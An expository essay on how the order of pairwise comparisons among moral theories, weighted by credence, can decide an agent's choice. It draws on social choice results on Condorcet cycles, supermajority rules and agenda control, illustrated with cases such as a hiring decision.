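# Agenda control and path dependence in sequential choice among moral theories

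## Choosing between moral theories two options at a time

Agenda control is the power to influence a decision by setting which options are compared and in what order. It is best known from committees and parliaments, where a chair can sometimes change the result without changing anyone's mind. Similarly, a person who is unsure which moral theory is true may compare options two at a time, each time keeping the option favored by the theories they consider more likely in total, and end up with a choice that depends on the order of the comparisons. This problem is relevant to both social choice theory, which studies how groups turn many individual rankings into one decision, and the philosophy of moral uncertainty, which studies how people should act when they do not know which moral principles are correct.

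Moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case, but she does not know whether she must give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

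Catholic theologians argued over such cases in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits compared two principles, and would permit an act if the principle allowing it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it.

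Some philosophers, among them Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that moral doubts of this kind affect what a person ought to do. They think a person ought to follow the true moral principles, whatever that person believes about morality. MacAskill and his co-authors reply with an example. Jane can order foie gras or a risotto that she would enjoy just as much. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral weight, but she gives some credence to the view that it has. The risotto is better on the second view and just as good on the first, so ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake of some kind. The example is persuasive but settles little, because neither view favours the foie gras, and the difficulty begins when theories favour different options.

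### Why a weighted average is not always available

A credence is a degree of belief that a moral theory is true, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, requires an agent's credences in the theories under consideration to add up to 1. The natural next step is to treat moral uncertainty like a gamble. Philosophers in this field use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option. If each theory assigns every option a number for its choiceworthiness, the agent can weight the numbers by credence and add them up:

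expected choiceworthiness of A = (credence in theory 1 × value of A on theory 1) + (credence in theory 2 × value of A on theory 2) + …

The agent then chooses the option with the highest total. This rule is called maximising expected choiceworthiness, and MacAskill and colleagues defend it for cases where the theories give options numerical values on a shared scale.

Moral theories often provide no measure of how much better one option is than another. Such theories are ordinal, meaning that they only rank options. Kant's ethics is a plausible example. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it seems to make no sense to ask which of those two gaps is wider. One can assign numbers to such a ranking, but they represent only the order, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well.

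If an agent averages scores across ordinal theories, weighted by credence, the winner can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in a theory that ranks X above Y, and 0.4 in another that ranks Y above X. If the better option scores 1 and the worse option 0 on each theory, X averages 0.6 and Y averages 0.4. Scoring the better option on the second theory 10 instead of 1 doesn't change that theory's ranking, but it raises Y's average to 4, while X's stays at 0.6.

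Other theories do measure the gaps between options, but each in its own units. Utilitarianism, in its simplest form, counts total wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. Both theories agree that saving two people in the same position is worth twice as much as saving one, but MacAskill and his co-authors show that this agreement doesn't fix a single exchange rate between their units. Imagine a drug that would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each, and a prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length in years. If both women are sixteen, saving each one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian count and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If both are sixty-four, the utilitarian figure is still 9, but the prioritarian figure is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so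 one prioritarian unit equals between sixteen and seventeen utilitarian units.

Averaging may still work in some cases, and MacAskill and his co-authors think that many theories can share a scale. But an agent with any credence in a merely ordinal theory cannot average across all the theories it has credence in, so it needs a rule that works from rankings.

### Theories as voters

Elections use such rules. An election produces a result from voters' rankings, even though nobody knows how to compare the strength of one voter's feelings with another's. MacAskill and his co-authors apply this to moral uncertainty by treating moral theories as voters, the agent's credence in a theory as the number of votes that voter holds, and the agent's verdict as the election result. A theory with credence 0.4 has 40 votes out of 100.

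The analogy between theories and voters is imperfect. Voters can misreport their preferences to get a better result, and much of voting theory is about discouraging them. An agent knows how its own theories rank the options, so this problem does not arise. A more serious difference is that some of an agent's theories may only rank the options, while others also measure how much is at stake. A count of credences treats them all alike. It would favour an act that is slightly better on theories with 51% of the credence and an atrocity on theories with the other 49%. That is a strong reason to count differently when the theories support a comparison of stakes, but not when they are merely ordinal and so have no stakes to compare.

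Majority voting has an unusually good defence when there are only two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that simple majority rule is the only rule that handles every possible pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when voters change their minds. Weighting each moral theory's vote by the agent's credence in it meets all of these requirements except equal treatment of voters. It should not meet that one, because a theory the agent finds barely credible ought not to count as much as one the agent nearly believes.

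Option A *beats* option B when the theories that rank A above B have more total credence than those that rank B above A. An option that beats every other option is a *Condorcet winner*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment thinker who advocated deciding elections by comparing candidates in pairs.

A Condorcet winner need not be the option most likely to be right. In another case from *Moral Uncertainty*, a judge named Julia is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but knows that if she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. She can convict (A), call for a retrial (B) or acquit (C). She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks them A, B, C; 34% in a version of common-sense morality that ranks them B, C, A; and 31% in a duty-based theory that ranks them C, B, A. The retrial is the Condorcet winner because it beats conviction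 by 65% to 35% and acquittal by 69% to 31%, but conviction is the most likely to be right, at 35%.

### A case without a winner

Pairwise comparison gives Julia a clear answer. It does not always do so, as *Moral Uncertainty* shows with a case called Hiring Decision. Jason, a manager at a large sales company, has three applicants for one job. Applicant A is a single mother with no other prospect of work. Applicant B is a recent graduate from a privileged background, with the best qualifications of the three. Applicant C is a young black man from a poor background who has other offers open to him, and whose qualifications fall between those of the other two. Jason is unsure which of these facts matter morally, and he divides his credence among three views:

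- 30% in a form of virtue theory, on which hiring the single mother is the compassionate thing to do and hiring purely for positive discrimination is disrespectful. It ranks the applicants A, B, C.
- 30% in a form of non-consequentialism, on which he should go by qualifications. It ranks them B, C, A.
- 40% in a form of consequentialism, on which he should do whatever most benefits society. It ranks them C, A, B.

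Adding up the credence on each side of each pair gives three verdicts.

| Comparison | Credence in favour | Credence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 30 + 40 = 70% | 30% | A beats B |
| B with C | 30 + 30 = 60% | 40% | B beats C |
| C with A | 30 + 40 = 70% | 30% | C beats A |

The verdicts run in a circle, called a *cycle*. No applicant beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. In 1785, Condorcet described such cycles in the majority preferences of a group, a discovery still called Condorcet's paradox.

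Each of Jason's three theories ranks the options consistently. The circle appears because a different pair of theories forms the majority in each comparison. Virtue theory and consequentialism put A above B, virtue theory and non-consequentialism put B above C, and non-consequentialism and consequentialism put C above A. An individual divided among theories can thus be incoherent in the same way as a committee whose members each have consistent rankings.

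MacAskill and his co-authors think that C is intuitively the right hire. The three rankings are rotations of one another, with each applicant in first, second and third place exactly once, so they think the ranking with the most credence should prevail. That is reasonable, but the table shows that 60% of Jason's credence favours B over C, which counts against hiring C.

Philosophers have proposed several rules that an agent could use instead of a series of pairwise comparisons:

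- My Favourite Theory: follow the single theory in which the agent has most credence.
- My Favourite Option: choose the option most likely to be right.
- The Borda Rule: score each option by how many options each theory ranks below and above it, weighted by credence.
- The Simpson–Kramer method: choose the option whose heaviest pairwise defeat is the lightest.
- Maximising expected choiceworthiness: choose the option with the highest credence-weighted average value, on a scale that all the theories share.
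- The moral parliament of Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*: do what a parliament of delegates for the theories would decide, with seats in proportion to credence.

The first four all pick C in Hiring Decision.

### Why compare in pairs at all

One reason to compare options in pairs, despite the many other rules available, is that options often arrive one after another. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, quotes the economist Duncan Black's account of ordinary committee procedure, in which someone makes a motion, someone else moves an amendment, the committee votes between them, and the winner is then put to a vote against the next amendment. Private decisions often follow the same pattern. A manager who interviews applicants over several weeks may compare each new applicant with the best so far, without ever considering the full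 list at once.

Comparing two options is also easier than ranking many. The agent only has to ask which of the two each theory ranks higher. Larger problems soon become too hard for anyone to judge. *Moral Uncertainty* describes a military case with four options and five theories, and its authors admit they have no intuition about which option is best.

Each single step also looks safe, because when there are only two options, My Favourite Option, the Borda Rule and the Simpson–Kramer method all select whichever one beats the other. An agent who accepts any of these rules can therefore accept each comparison on its own. Disagreement arises only when the agent makes several comparisons in sequence.

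An agent can compare two options, then compare the winner with the next option, and so on until none remain. This procedure, called an *amendment agenda*, takes only nine comparisons for ten options, whereas comparing every pair would take 45. An *agenda* is the list of options put to the agent, together with the order and form in which the agent compares them. The *agenda setter* is whoever or whatever fixes the agenda. It may be another party, a circumstance such as the dates on which applicants happened to apply, or the agent itself.

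A choice shows *path dependence* when the final result varies with the order of the steps while the options, the rankings and the credences stay the same. Economists have long studied the opposite property, *path independence*, which holds when dividing a menu into parts, choosing from each part, and then choosing among the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several sets of axioms for it.

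A Condorcet winner prevents path dependence in an amendment agenda because it wins every comparison it enters, regardless of the order. None of Jason's applicants is a Condorcet winner. He also compares only two of the three pairs of applicants, so he can fill the post without making the third comparison, which would have revealed the cycle.

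## When the comparisons form a cycle

Many agents who are divided among moral theories will never face a cycle like Jason's. If an agent gives one theory more than half of their credence, that theory decides every comparison, so the verdicts match its ranking. Exactly half is also enough to prevent a cycle, because no option can then beat one that the theory ranks higher.

### Rankings that fit along a line

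Cycles also cannot arise if every theory's ranking fits along one line. Suppose a defence minister can stay out of a neighbouring country's civil war, send a small force to protect civilians, or invade. These options run from the least force to the most. The minister divides her credence among three views:

- 35% in a nearly pacifist view, which ranks them: stay out, small force, invade.
- 25% in a view on which she must protect civilians with as little force as possible. It ranks them: small force, invade, stay out.
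- 40% in a form of consequentialism, which ranks them: invade, small force, stay out.

Each view has a favourite point on the line and ranks options lower the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such rankings *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed that the winner is then the median voter's favourite, as Grofman and Feld (1992) recount in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*. For the minister, the median is the small force, where credence added up from the "stay out" end first passes half (35 + 25 = 60%). The small force beats staying out by 65% to 35%, and invasion by 60% to 40%.

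Suppose the minister learns that a small force would prolong the war and lead to more deaths than either alternative. Her consequentialist view now ranks invading first, staying out second, and the small force last. Nothing else changes, but staying out now beats the small force by 75% to 25%, the small force still beats invasion by 60% to 40%, and invasion beats staying out by 65% to 35%. No order of the options along the line makes every ranking single-peaked, because the middle option of three can never come last in a single-peaked ranking, and here each option comes last in one of the rankings. The same is true of Jason's three applicants.

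### How much the exact credences matter

When there are three theories and none has half or more of the credence, any two of them outvote the third. Credences of 34%, 33% and 33% therefore produce the same verdicts as credences of 49%, 49% and 2%, though the margins differ. Jason would escape his cycle only if his credence in one of his three views reached half. An agent can thus be confident that it faces a cycle while being quite unsure of its credences, and the cycle can depend on a theory it barely believes.

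Exact credences matter more when there are more theories. In the military case from MacAskill and colleagues, a commander has to get aid to a town through enemy territory, and she gives none of her five theories a credence above 5/16. Bombing a hospital beats bombing an ammunition factory, which beats making no attack, which beats arming her soldiers heavily, which beats bombing the hospital. If her credence in the strictest non-consequentialist theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4 and her other credences shrink in proportion, the verdict between bombing the factory and arming the soldiers heavily reverses, but the cycle through all four options remains.

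### How often random rankings form a cycle

Social choice theorists usually start from a model in which each voter independently picks a strict ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Three options allow six rankings, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Embar and Zeilberger find in *Counting Condorcet* that 12 of these, or 5.6%, result in a cycle.

The number is easy to check. Each of the three verdicts in a cycle needs at least two of the three votes, so the cycle needs at least six votes. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the verdicts, so each of the three voters must supply exactly two votes. This happens only when the voters hold the three rotations of a single ranking, one each. There are two such sets of rotations and six ways to assign each set to the voters, which makes 12. The model gives the voters equal weight, but the figure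 also holds for any three theories whose credences are all below half, since any two still outvote the third.

As the number of voters grows, the rate approaches 1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3), or about 8.77%, a limit Georges-Théodule Guilbaud found in 1952. The rate would be 25% if all eight possible sets of three verdicts were equally likely, because two of them are circular. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, explains that the rate is lower because each voter's own ranking is free of cycles, which makes the group's verdicts more likely to be free of them too.

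Harrison-Trainor also collects the probabilities for larger numbers of options. The table converts them into the chance that there is no Condorcet winner.

| Options | Three voters | Very many voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 31.5% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 41.5% |

The chance that there is no Condorcet winner keeps rising as options are added. With three voters and a large number n of options, the chance that there is one is roughly 2.78/√n, which is below 10% for a thousand options (Sauermann 2022, *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*).

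### What surveys of real elections find

Real elections produce far fewer cycles than this model predicts. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found that 2 of 538 American elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and none of 328 Australian elections lacked a Condorcet winner. One of the two American cases was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. Head to head, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

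Cycles also seem rare in national elections. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) reconstructed voters' rankings from surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries. They found one apparent cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups.

One likely reason is that voters' preferences in partisan elections largely line up from left to right, as the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government notes, so they are close to single-peaked. Another is the large number of voters. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) prove that if a population leans at all among three options, and the leaning is not circular, the chance of a cycle in a random sample of voters approaches zero as the sample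 grows.

An agent with three or five moral theories cannot count on either of these. It resembles a small committee more than a national electorate, and small polls are less likely to have a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 mostly small polls from a free online voting service, and only 73.6% had one. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found a winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300. Ties probably explain some of the polls without a winner. They are common when a few people have one vote each and rarer when credences are unequal.

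How often a Condorcet winner exists also depends on what people are ranking. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports one in 86% of the elections in its datasets, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities. In another 28% of the city elections, at least one city was unbeaten but tied with another. In the remaining third or so, every city lost to at least one other.

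### Whether cycles are too rare to matter

These figures don't settle whether cycles among moral theories are too rare to worry about, because moral theories are neither voters nor random rankings. MacAskill and colleagues write that Condorcet winners often do not exist, but they support this with a constructed case, Jason's, and not with a count of how often this happens.

Some features of moral theories should make cycles rarer. Philosophers test their theories against many of the same intuitions, so the theories agree about a great deal. When they disagree, the options can sometimes be ordered on a single scale, as with how much of one's income one should give away.

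Other features should make cycles more common. Theories often differ over which facts count, as Jason's do, so each may put a different option first for a reason that the others ignore. Sauermann shows how much patterned disagreement can raise the rate. She proves that Condorcet winners are scarcest when voters choose at random among the rotations of a single ranking, rather than among all rankings, as William Gehrlein had argued. With three voters and three options, 6 of the 27 combinations are then cyclic, or 22%, four times the rate for random rankings. With eight options, her formula gives a 66% chance that there is no winner, compared with 27% for random rankings. This doesn't contradict the result of Tsetlin and colleagues, which covers very large samples and excludes populations whose preferences already lean toward a cycle.

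Even if each decision had a 5.6% chance of producing a cycle, an agent that faced twenty independent decisions would have about a 68% chance of meeting at least one. The decisions may be related, though. Jason would meet the same cycle whenever three applicants had the same mix of merits.

The reply is weakest when someone else chooses the options. Ten options contain 120 different sets of three. If three theories rank the ten at random and none holds half the credence, on average between six and seven of those sets form a cycle, and an agenda setter who knows the rankings can look for one. A Condorcet winner among the ten doesn't prevent this if the setter leaves it off the list. Barbaro and Kurella found four elections with a cycle below a Condorcet winner. A setter who can invent new options has even more freedom, and Grofman and Feld report that there is almost never a Condorcet winner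 when options can vary along two or more dimensions. The low rates of cycles in elections are therefore good evidence only about menus that nobody has designed.

### Asking for more than a bare majority

An agent could try to avoid cycles by requiring a supermajority, so that it replaces its current option only if the theories favouring the alternative have more than, say, 60% of its credence.

Requiring more than two-thirds of the credence behind each verdict rules out cycles among three options. Each theory's own ranking has no cycles, so it can match at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle. The average credence behind the three verdicts is therefore at most two-thirds, so at least one verdict must fall short of the threshold.

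The majorities in longer cycles can exceed this threshold, as MacIver (2017) points out in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* For example, four theories with 25% credence each might rank four options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. A then beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with 75% of the credence. With N options in the same pattern, each majority is 1 − 1/N, so no fixed threshold short of unanimity prevents every cycle.

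Supermajorities do make cycles rarer. Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, conclude that cycles become rare events once the threshold exceeds 53%. Their model treats every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings as equally likely, and they derive an upper bound on the share of those divisions that contain a cycle. For n options and a threshold τ, the bound is

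n! × ((1 − τ)/0.4714)^(n!)

MacIver noticed that this upper bound on the probability of a cycle gives no information when there are few options. With three options and a threshold of 54%, the bound is 5.18, but a probability can never exceed 1. The bound becomes small only at six options. MacIver's simulation found cycles in about 6% of three-option cases under a bare majority, and about a quarter of those cycles remained at a 54% threshold. A threshold of 59% was needed to bring the rate below one in a thousand.

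The bound is tiny for larger numbers of options, but that gives a morally uncertain agent little reassurance. Seven options have 5,040 possible rankings, and the model spreads the votes over all of them, so nearly every pair of options splits close to evenly and neither side reaches the threshold. Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, writes that cycles are rare "for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare." An agent with three theories has credence in at most three rankings, so lopsided verdicts are common. Even the weakest verdict in Jason's cycle has 60% of his credence, so the cycle remains under any threshold below 60%.

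Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, draws the same lesson for moral uncertainty. He considers the idea that a theory with minuscule credence should not decide what an agent does. In his view, this is a weaker form of My Favourite Option and leads to the same kind of cyclic behaviour, just as supermajority rules lead to the same paradoxes as majority rule, only less often.

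An agent can still rule out cycles by basing the threshold on its credences. If its favourite theory has credence p, it can require more than 1 − p for every verdict. No verdict can then go against the favourite theory, so the verdicts can't form a cycle. But this gives one theory a veto, even if the agent thinks that theory is probably false.

For Jason, whose favourite theory has 40%, one option beats another only if more than 60% of his credence favours it. B no longer beats C, so the cycle is gone. But C doesn't beat B either, so he keeps whichever of the two he already has. If he starts with B and considers C and then A, he keeps B over C and then replaces B with A, even though 70% of his credence favours C over A. If he starts with C, he keeps C throughout.

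## How the order of comparison selects the outcome

Jason can compare his three applicants in three ways, depending on which one he leaves until last. Suppose he judges each pair without thinking about later comparisons and never returns to an applicant he has rejected.

| First comparison | Second comparison | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 70% to 30% | C beats A, 70% to 30% | C |
| B beats C, 60% to 40% | A beats B, 70% to 30% | A |
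| C beats A, 70% to 30% | B beats C, 60% to 40% | B |

He always hires the applicant who comes in last. Each applicant loses to only one of the others, and the one who would beat the last applicant has already been eliminated. If A comes last, for example, B has eliminated C, the only applicant who beats A.

The defence minister is in the same position once she learns that a small force would prolong the war. If she leaves either staying out or invasion until last, she chooses that option.

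Parliaments often settle the order by convention. In *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2017) mention several conventions, such as putting the most extreme proposal first, putting the status quo last, or taking proposals in the order they arrived. None of these conventions is neutral. For example, an agent that habitually compares doing nothing last will choose to do nothing whenever its three options form a cycle.

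With more than three options, the option that comes last does not always win. The commander who has to get aid through enemy territory can compare her four options in 24 orders. Ten of these orders end with her bombing the hospital, six with her bombing the ammunition factory, six with her arming her soldiers heavily, and two with her making no attack. Making no attack wins only if it comes last and arming the soldiers comes just before it, because arming the soldiers is the only option it beats.

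### Any option in the top cycle can win

The *top cycle* is the smallest set of options whose members each beat every option outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that option. Otherwise, if there are no ties, it contains at least three options. Jason's three applicants are all in the top cycle, and so are the commander's four options. If Jason could also leave the post empty, and all his theories ranked that last, the top cycle would still consist of the three applicants.

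*Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* (Miller 1977) showed that an option can win an amendment agenda under some order if and only if it is in the top cycle. This assumes that there are no ties and that the voters, or here the agent, judge each pair on its merits.

Only a member of the top cycle can win. A member eventually enters the comparisons and beats any outsider the agent then holds. After that, only another member can replace it.

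To show that every member can win, Bredereck and colleagues give a recipe for the agenda. It relies on a theorem that Harary and Moser published in 1966, which implies that one can arrange the members of a top cycle in a single ring, with each beating the next. Suppose the setter wants X to win, and the ring runs from X to Y₁, then Y₂, and so on to Yₖ, which beats X. The setter then does the following:

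1. Put all the options outside the top cycle first, in any order.
2. Introduce Yₖ, which beats whichever outsider the agent now holds.
3. Introduce the others in reverse order, down to Y₁. Each newcomer beats the option that came just before it.
4. Introduce X, which beats Y₁.

The commander's ring runs from making no attack to arming the soldiers, bombing the hospital, bombing the factory, and back to making no attack. A setter who wants no attack should therefore start with bombing the factory, then introduce bombing the hospital, giving the soldiers heavy arms, and finally making no attack.

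The ring always exists because we can build it from a smaller one. Take any ring that leaves out some members of the top cycle. If one of those members beats part of the ring and loses to part of it, it fits between some option that beats it and a next option that it beats. Otherwise, every member left out either beats the whole ring or loses to the whole ring. Some member that loses to the ring must then beat some member that beats the ring, since otherwise a smaller set would beat everything outside it, and the top cycle is the smallest such set. These two members fit into the ring together, with the one that loses to the ring placed before the other.

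The top cycle can be large and can even include an option that every theory ranks below some other option. The setter is therefore not limited to options with a good claim to be best.

A setter who knows nothing about the agent's views can still improve a favourite's chances by putting it last, because moving an option later can help it but never hurt it. Suppose an option wins from an earlier place in the order. It must then beat the option held when it arrives and every option that follows. If the setter swaps it with the next option, it will face either that option or the held one. It beats both of them and all later options, so it still wins.

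### Accepting or rejecting options one at a time

Sometimes an agent has to decide on each option before comparing it with the rest, as when job offers expire one after another. In a *successive agenda*, the agent considers each option in turn and either accepts it, which ends the process, or rejects it for good. Parliaments in France, Germany, Spain and much of the rest of Europe vote this way, while those of Britain, Sweden and the United States use amendment agendas.

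The usual rule is to accept an option if a majority prefers it to everything still to come. For a morally uncertain agent, a majority means theories that together have more than half of the credence. None of Jason's applicants is the favourite of such a majority, so he rejects whoever comes first and then picks between the other two. He hires B if A comes first, C if B comes first, and A if C comes first. An agenda setter can therefore get any applicant hired by starting with the one who would beat that applicant.

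A Condorcet winner can also lose under a successive agenda, though not under an amendment agenda. For Julia, the judge, the Condorcet winner is to call for a retrial. Suppose that she must decide whether to call for one before she considers a verdict. Only 34% of her credence is in a theory that ranks the retrial first, so she rejects it. She then compares conviction with acquittal and acquits by 65% to 35%, even though 69% of her credence favours a retrial over acquittal. Bredereck and colleagues point out that a Condorcet winner is sure to win under a successive agenda only if it is last or second to last in the order.

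*On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majority Rule* (Yang, 2023) examines a rule that Horan and Sprumont proposed in 2021 because the amendment and successive procedures fail several basic requirements. The rule eliminates every option that loses to an option earlier on the agenda, then selects the latest survivor. It has other merits, but Jason's choice still depends on the order. Of the six ways to list his applicants, two lead him to hire A, two B and two C.

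### What an agenda setter can do

The setter can do more than choose the order. Suppose a recruiter wants Jason to hire B, the graduate from a privileged background, although Jason has 70% credence in moral theories that favour A over B. The table shows five ways the recruiter could use an amendment agenda to get this result.

| Power | What the recruiter does | What the recruiter needs |
|---|---|---|
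| Ordering | Has Jason compare A with C, and introduces B last | To know that the three verdicts form a cycle |
| Adding | If only A and B have applied, finds C and has Jason compare C with A before he considers B | To know how Jason's theories would rank a new applicant, and to be able to find one |
| Omitting | Keeps A off the list | To know that B beats everyone left on it, and to keep Jason from learning of A |
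| Stopping | Has Jason compare B with C, and closes the search before he considers A | To know that B beats C, and to control the deadline |
| Reopening | After Jason has settled on C, asks him to look at B again | To know that B beats C, and to have a manager who reconsiders people he has rejected |

Adding C is the least obvious of these. If A and B were the only applicants, Jason would hire A. C eliminates A before B arrives, but doesn't get the job.

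When there is a Condorcet winner, the setter can't change the outcome by reordering the comparisons, or by reopening them once the agent holds that option. But the setter can still leave it off the list or stop before the agent reaches it. If Julia has to announce her decision after comparing only conviction with acquittal, she acquits without considering a retrial.

A setter who can both reopen comparisons and stop them doesn't need to plan the order in advance. Whatever option the agent starts with, the setter can keep offering an option from the ring that beats the current one, until the agent holds the one the setter wants. The setter must then stop, because another option in the ring beats that one too.

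To do all of this, an agenda setter must know the agent's credences and rankings, or at least the verdicts they produce. The recruiter doesn't need to know that Jason has 40% credence in consequentialism, since any two of his theories outvote the third. A setter also needs to know only the verdicts along the chain that leads to the favourite.

An agent may reveal these verdicts without meaning to. Jason might explain his moral doubts to a colleague, or the recruiter might infer his views from earlier hires or ask him about hypothetical applicants, two at a time. An agent that sets its own agenda already has all the information, which makes self-deception easy. Someone who wants to keep their money could leave that option until last and then sincerely report that it won a fair comparison.

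### Why the setter does not need anyone to lie

One common argument for rules that always select a Condorcet winner is that they leave voters few chances to gain by lying. MacAskill and colleagues give this argument no weight because moral theories, unlike voters, cannot misreport their preferences.

This is a good reply to the worry about lying, but agenda control is a separate problem. The same true rankings and credences can lead Jason to any of the three hires. The recruiter can gain an advantage just by choosing which questions to ask, even when the applicants are real, the descriptions are accurate, and Jason answers each question as his credences require.

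Committee members can defend themselves against the chair's choice of order by voting strategically, but an agent divided among theories lacks this defence. Suppose Jason's three theories were members of a committee, with 30, 30 and 40 votes, and the chair put B last. If all three voted sincerely, C would beat A and then lose to B, the applicant whom the member with 40 votes likes least. That member could do better by voting for A over C in the first round, against their own preference. A would then win that round by 70 votes to 30 and go on to beat B. Legislators sometimes vote this way, according to a study by Enelow and Koehler of votes in the US House of Representatives in 1977, which Bredereck and colleagues quote.

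A moral theory only ranks the options and cannot vote tactically, so the setter can reliably predict the result of every comparison from the rankings. Jason himself could choose tactically, as the committee member does, but only by looking ahead to later comparisons, and an agent who judges each pair as it comes doesn't look ahead.

### How hard it is to find a winning agenda

Computer scientists have found that agenda control is easy enough to carry out in practice when the choice is among rival options. Bredereck and colleagues give methods that find a suitable agenda or show that none exists. For an amendment agenda with n voters and m options, the number of steps is roughly proportional to n·m² + m³. With five theories as the voters and twenty options, that comes to 10,000, which is trivial for a computer. A successive agenda takes fewer steps, about n·m². Yang shows that the two-stage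 rule is also easy to control.

Bredereck and colleagues also tested how often reordering could change the result, using 136 sets of real rankings from a public library of preference data, none of them from parliaments. With amendment agendas, reordering never changed the winner in the 108 sets with three or four options, and in the 28 sets with more options, an average of 3.4% of the losing options could have won under another order. Successive agendas were easier to control, with averages of 15.7% for sets with three or four options and 9.9% for sets with more. They conclude that successful agenda control is very rare in practice.

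This is some reassurance for voters, but less for a morally uncertain agent, who cannot count on there being a Condorcet winner. The test also covered only reordering a fixed list, not adding or omitting options or stopping early.

Control is harder when the setter has incomplete information. If the setter knows only part of each voter's ranking, working out whether an option could still win is NP-complete for both procedures, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Working out whether an option is certain to win is similarly hard for amendment agendas but easy for successive ones. These results describe how the difficulty grows as problems get larger, and small problems remain easy. Six options have only 360 amendment agendas, since swapping the first two makes no difference, so a setter could try them all.

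Conitzer, Lang and Xia, in *How Hard Is It to Control Sequential Elections Via the Agenda?*, reach a more encouraging conclusion about a different kind of agenda. In their model, the setter chooses the order of linked yes-or-no questions. A town of 30 voters, for example, has to decide whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court:

- Ten voters want only the pool, or failing that only the court. They would rather have neither than both.
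- Ten want only the court, or failing that only the pool. They too would rather have neither than both.
- Ten want both. Their second choice is the pool alone, and their third is the court alone.

Suppose people vote optimistically, assuming the later decision will go their way. If the pool comes first, the first and last groups approve it, and the first two groups then reject the court. If the court comes first, the last two groups approve it, and the town ends up with a court and no pool.

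With many linked questions, finding an order that produces a chosen result is NP-complete, and Conitzer and colleagues see this difficulty as a point in favour of deciding questions in sequence. The setter also needs to know how each voter would vote on each question after every possible set of earlier decisions. For ten questions, a full list would contain 196,830 entries per voter. A much shorter description is usually enough, because a vote on one question tends to depend on only a few others.

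Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is limited, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy most of the time. They show that control is easy when each question depends on at most one other and the pattern of dependence is the same for all voters. If no question depends on any other, the setter has no influence because every order gives the same result.

Even without optimistic voting, the order can matter when propositions are logically connected. *The Condorcet set* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2014) shows that settling some of these propositions by majority can force the answers to others.

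### Whether it is wrong for the order to decide

One could argue that it doesn't matter if the order of comparison determines the outcome. If every option in a cycle loses to another, then none of them is best, and perhaps the agent may choose any of them. The agent has to choose somehow, and relying on the order of comparison may be no worse than tossing a coin.

The work of Nehring and colleagues supports this view. They argue that when the majority's verdicts are inconsistent, a believer in majority rule can defend any consistent set of judgements that no other consistent set improves on. One set improves on another if it has at least as much support on every issue and more on some. When the judgements are rankings, the options that come top in at least one defensible ranking are exactly the members of the top cycle. In their view, majority rule is still coherent, but its supporters may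 have to accept more than one answer.

The opposing view appeals to path independence, the condition Plott studied, on which dividing up a menu makes no difference to the choice. Write f(S) for whatever an agent would choose from a menu S. The condition requires that, for any two menus S and T,

f(S ∪ T) = f(f(S) ∪ f(T))

Jason cannot meet this condition. If he divides his applicants into {A, B} and {C}, he picks A from the first group and then C over A. If he divides them into {B, C} and {A}, he picks B and then A over B. To meet the condition, his choice from the full list would have to be both C and A. Declaring all three acceptable doesn't help, because each way of dividing the list still leads to a single applicant.

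The condition is attractive because the way a menu is divided is usually an accident. None of Jason's theories attaches importance to the interview dates. If the dates decide whom he hires, something he thinks morally irrelevant has made the difference.

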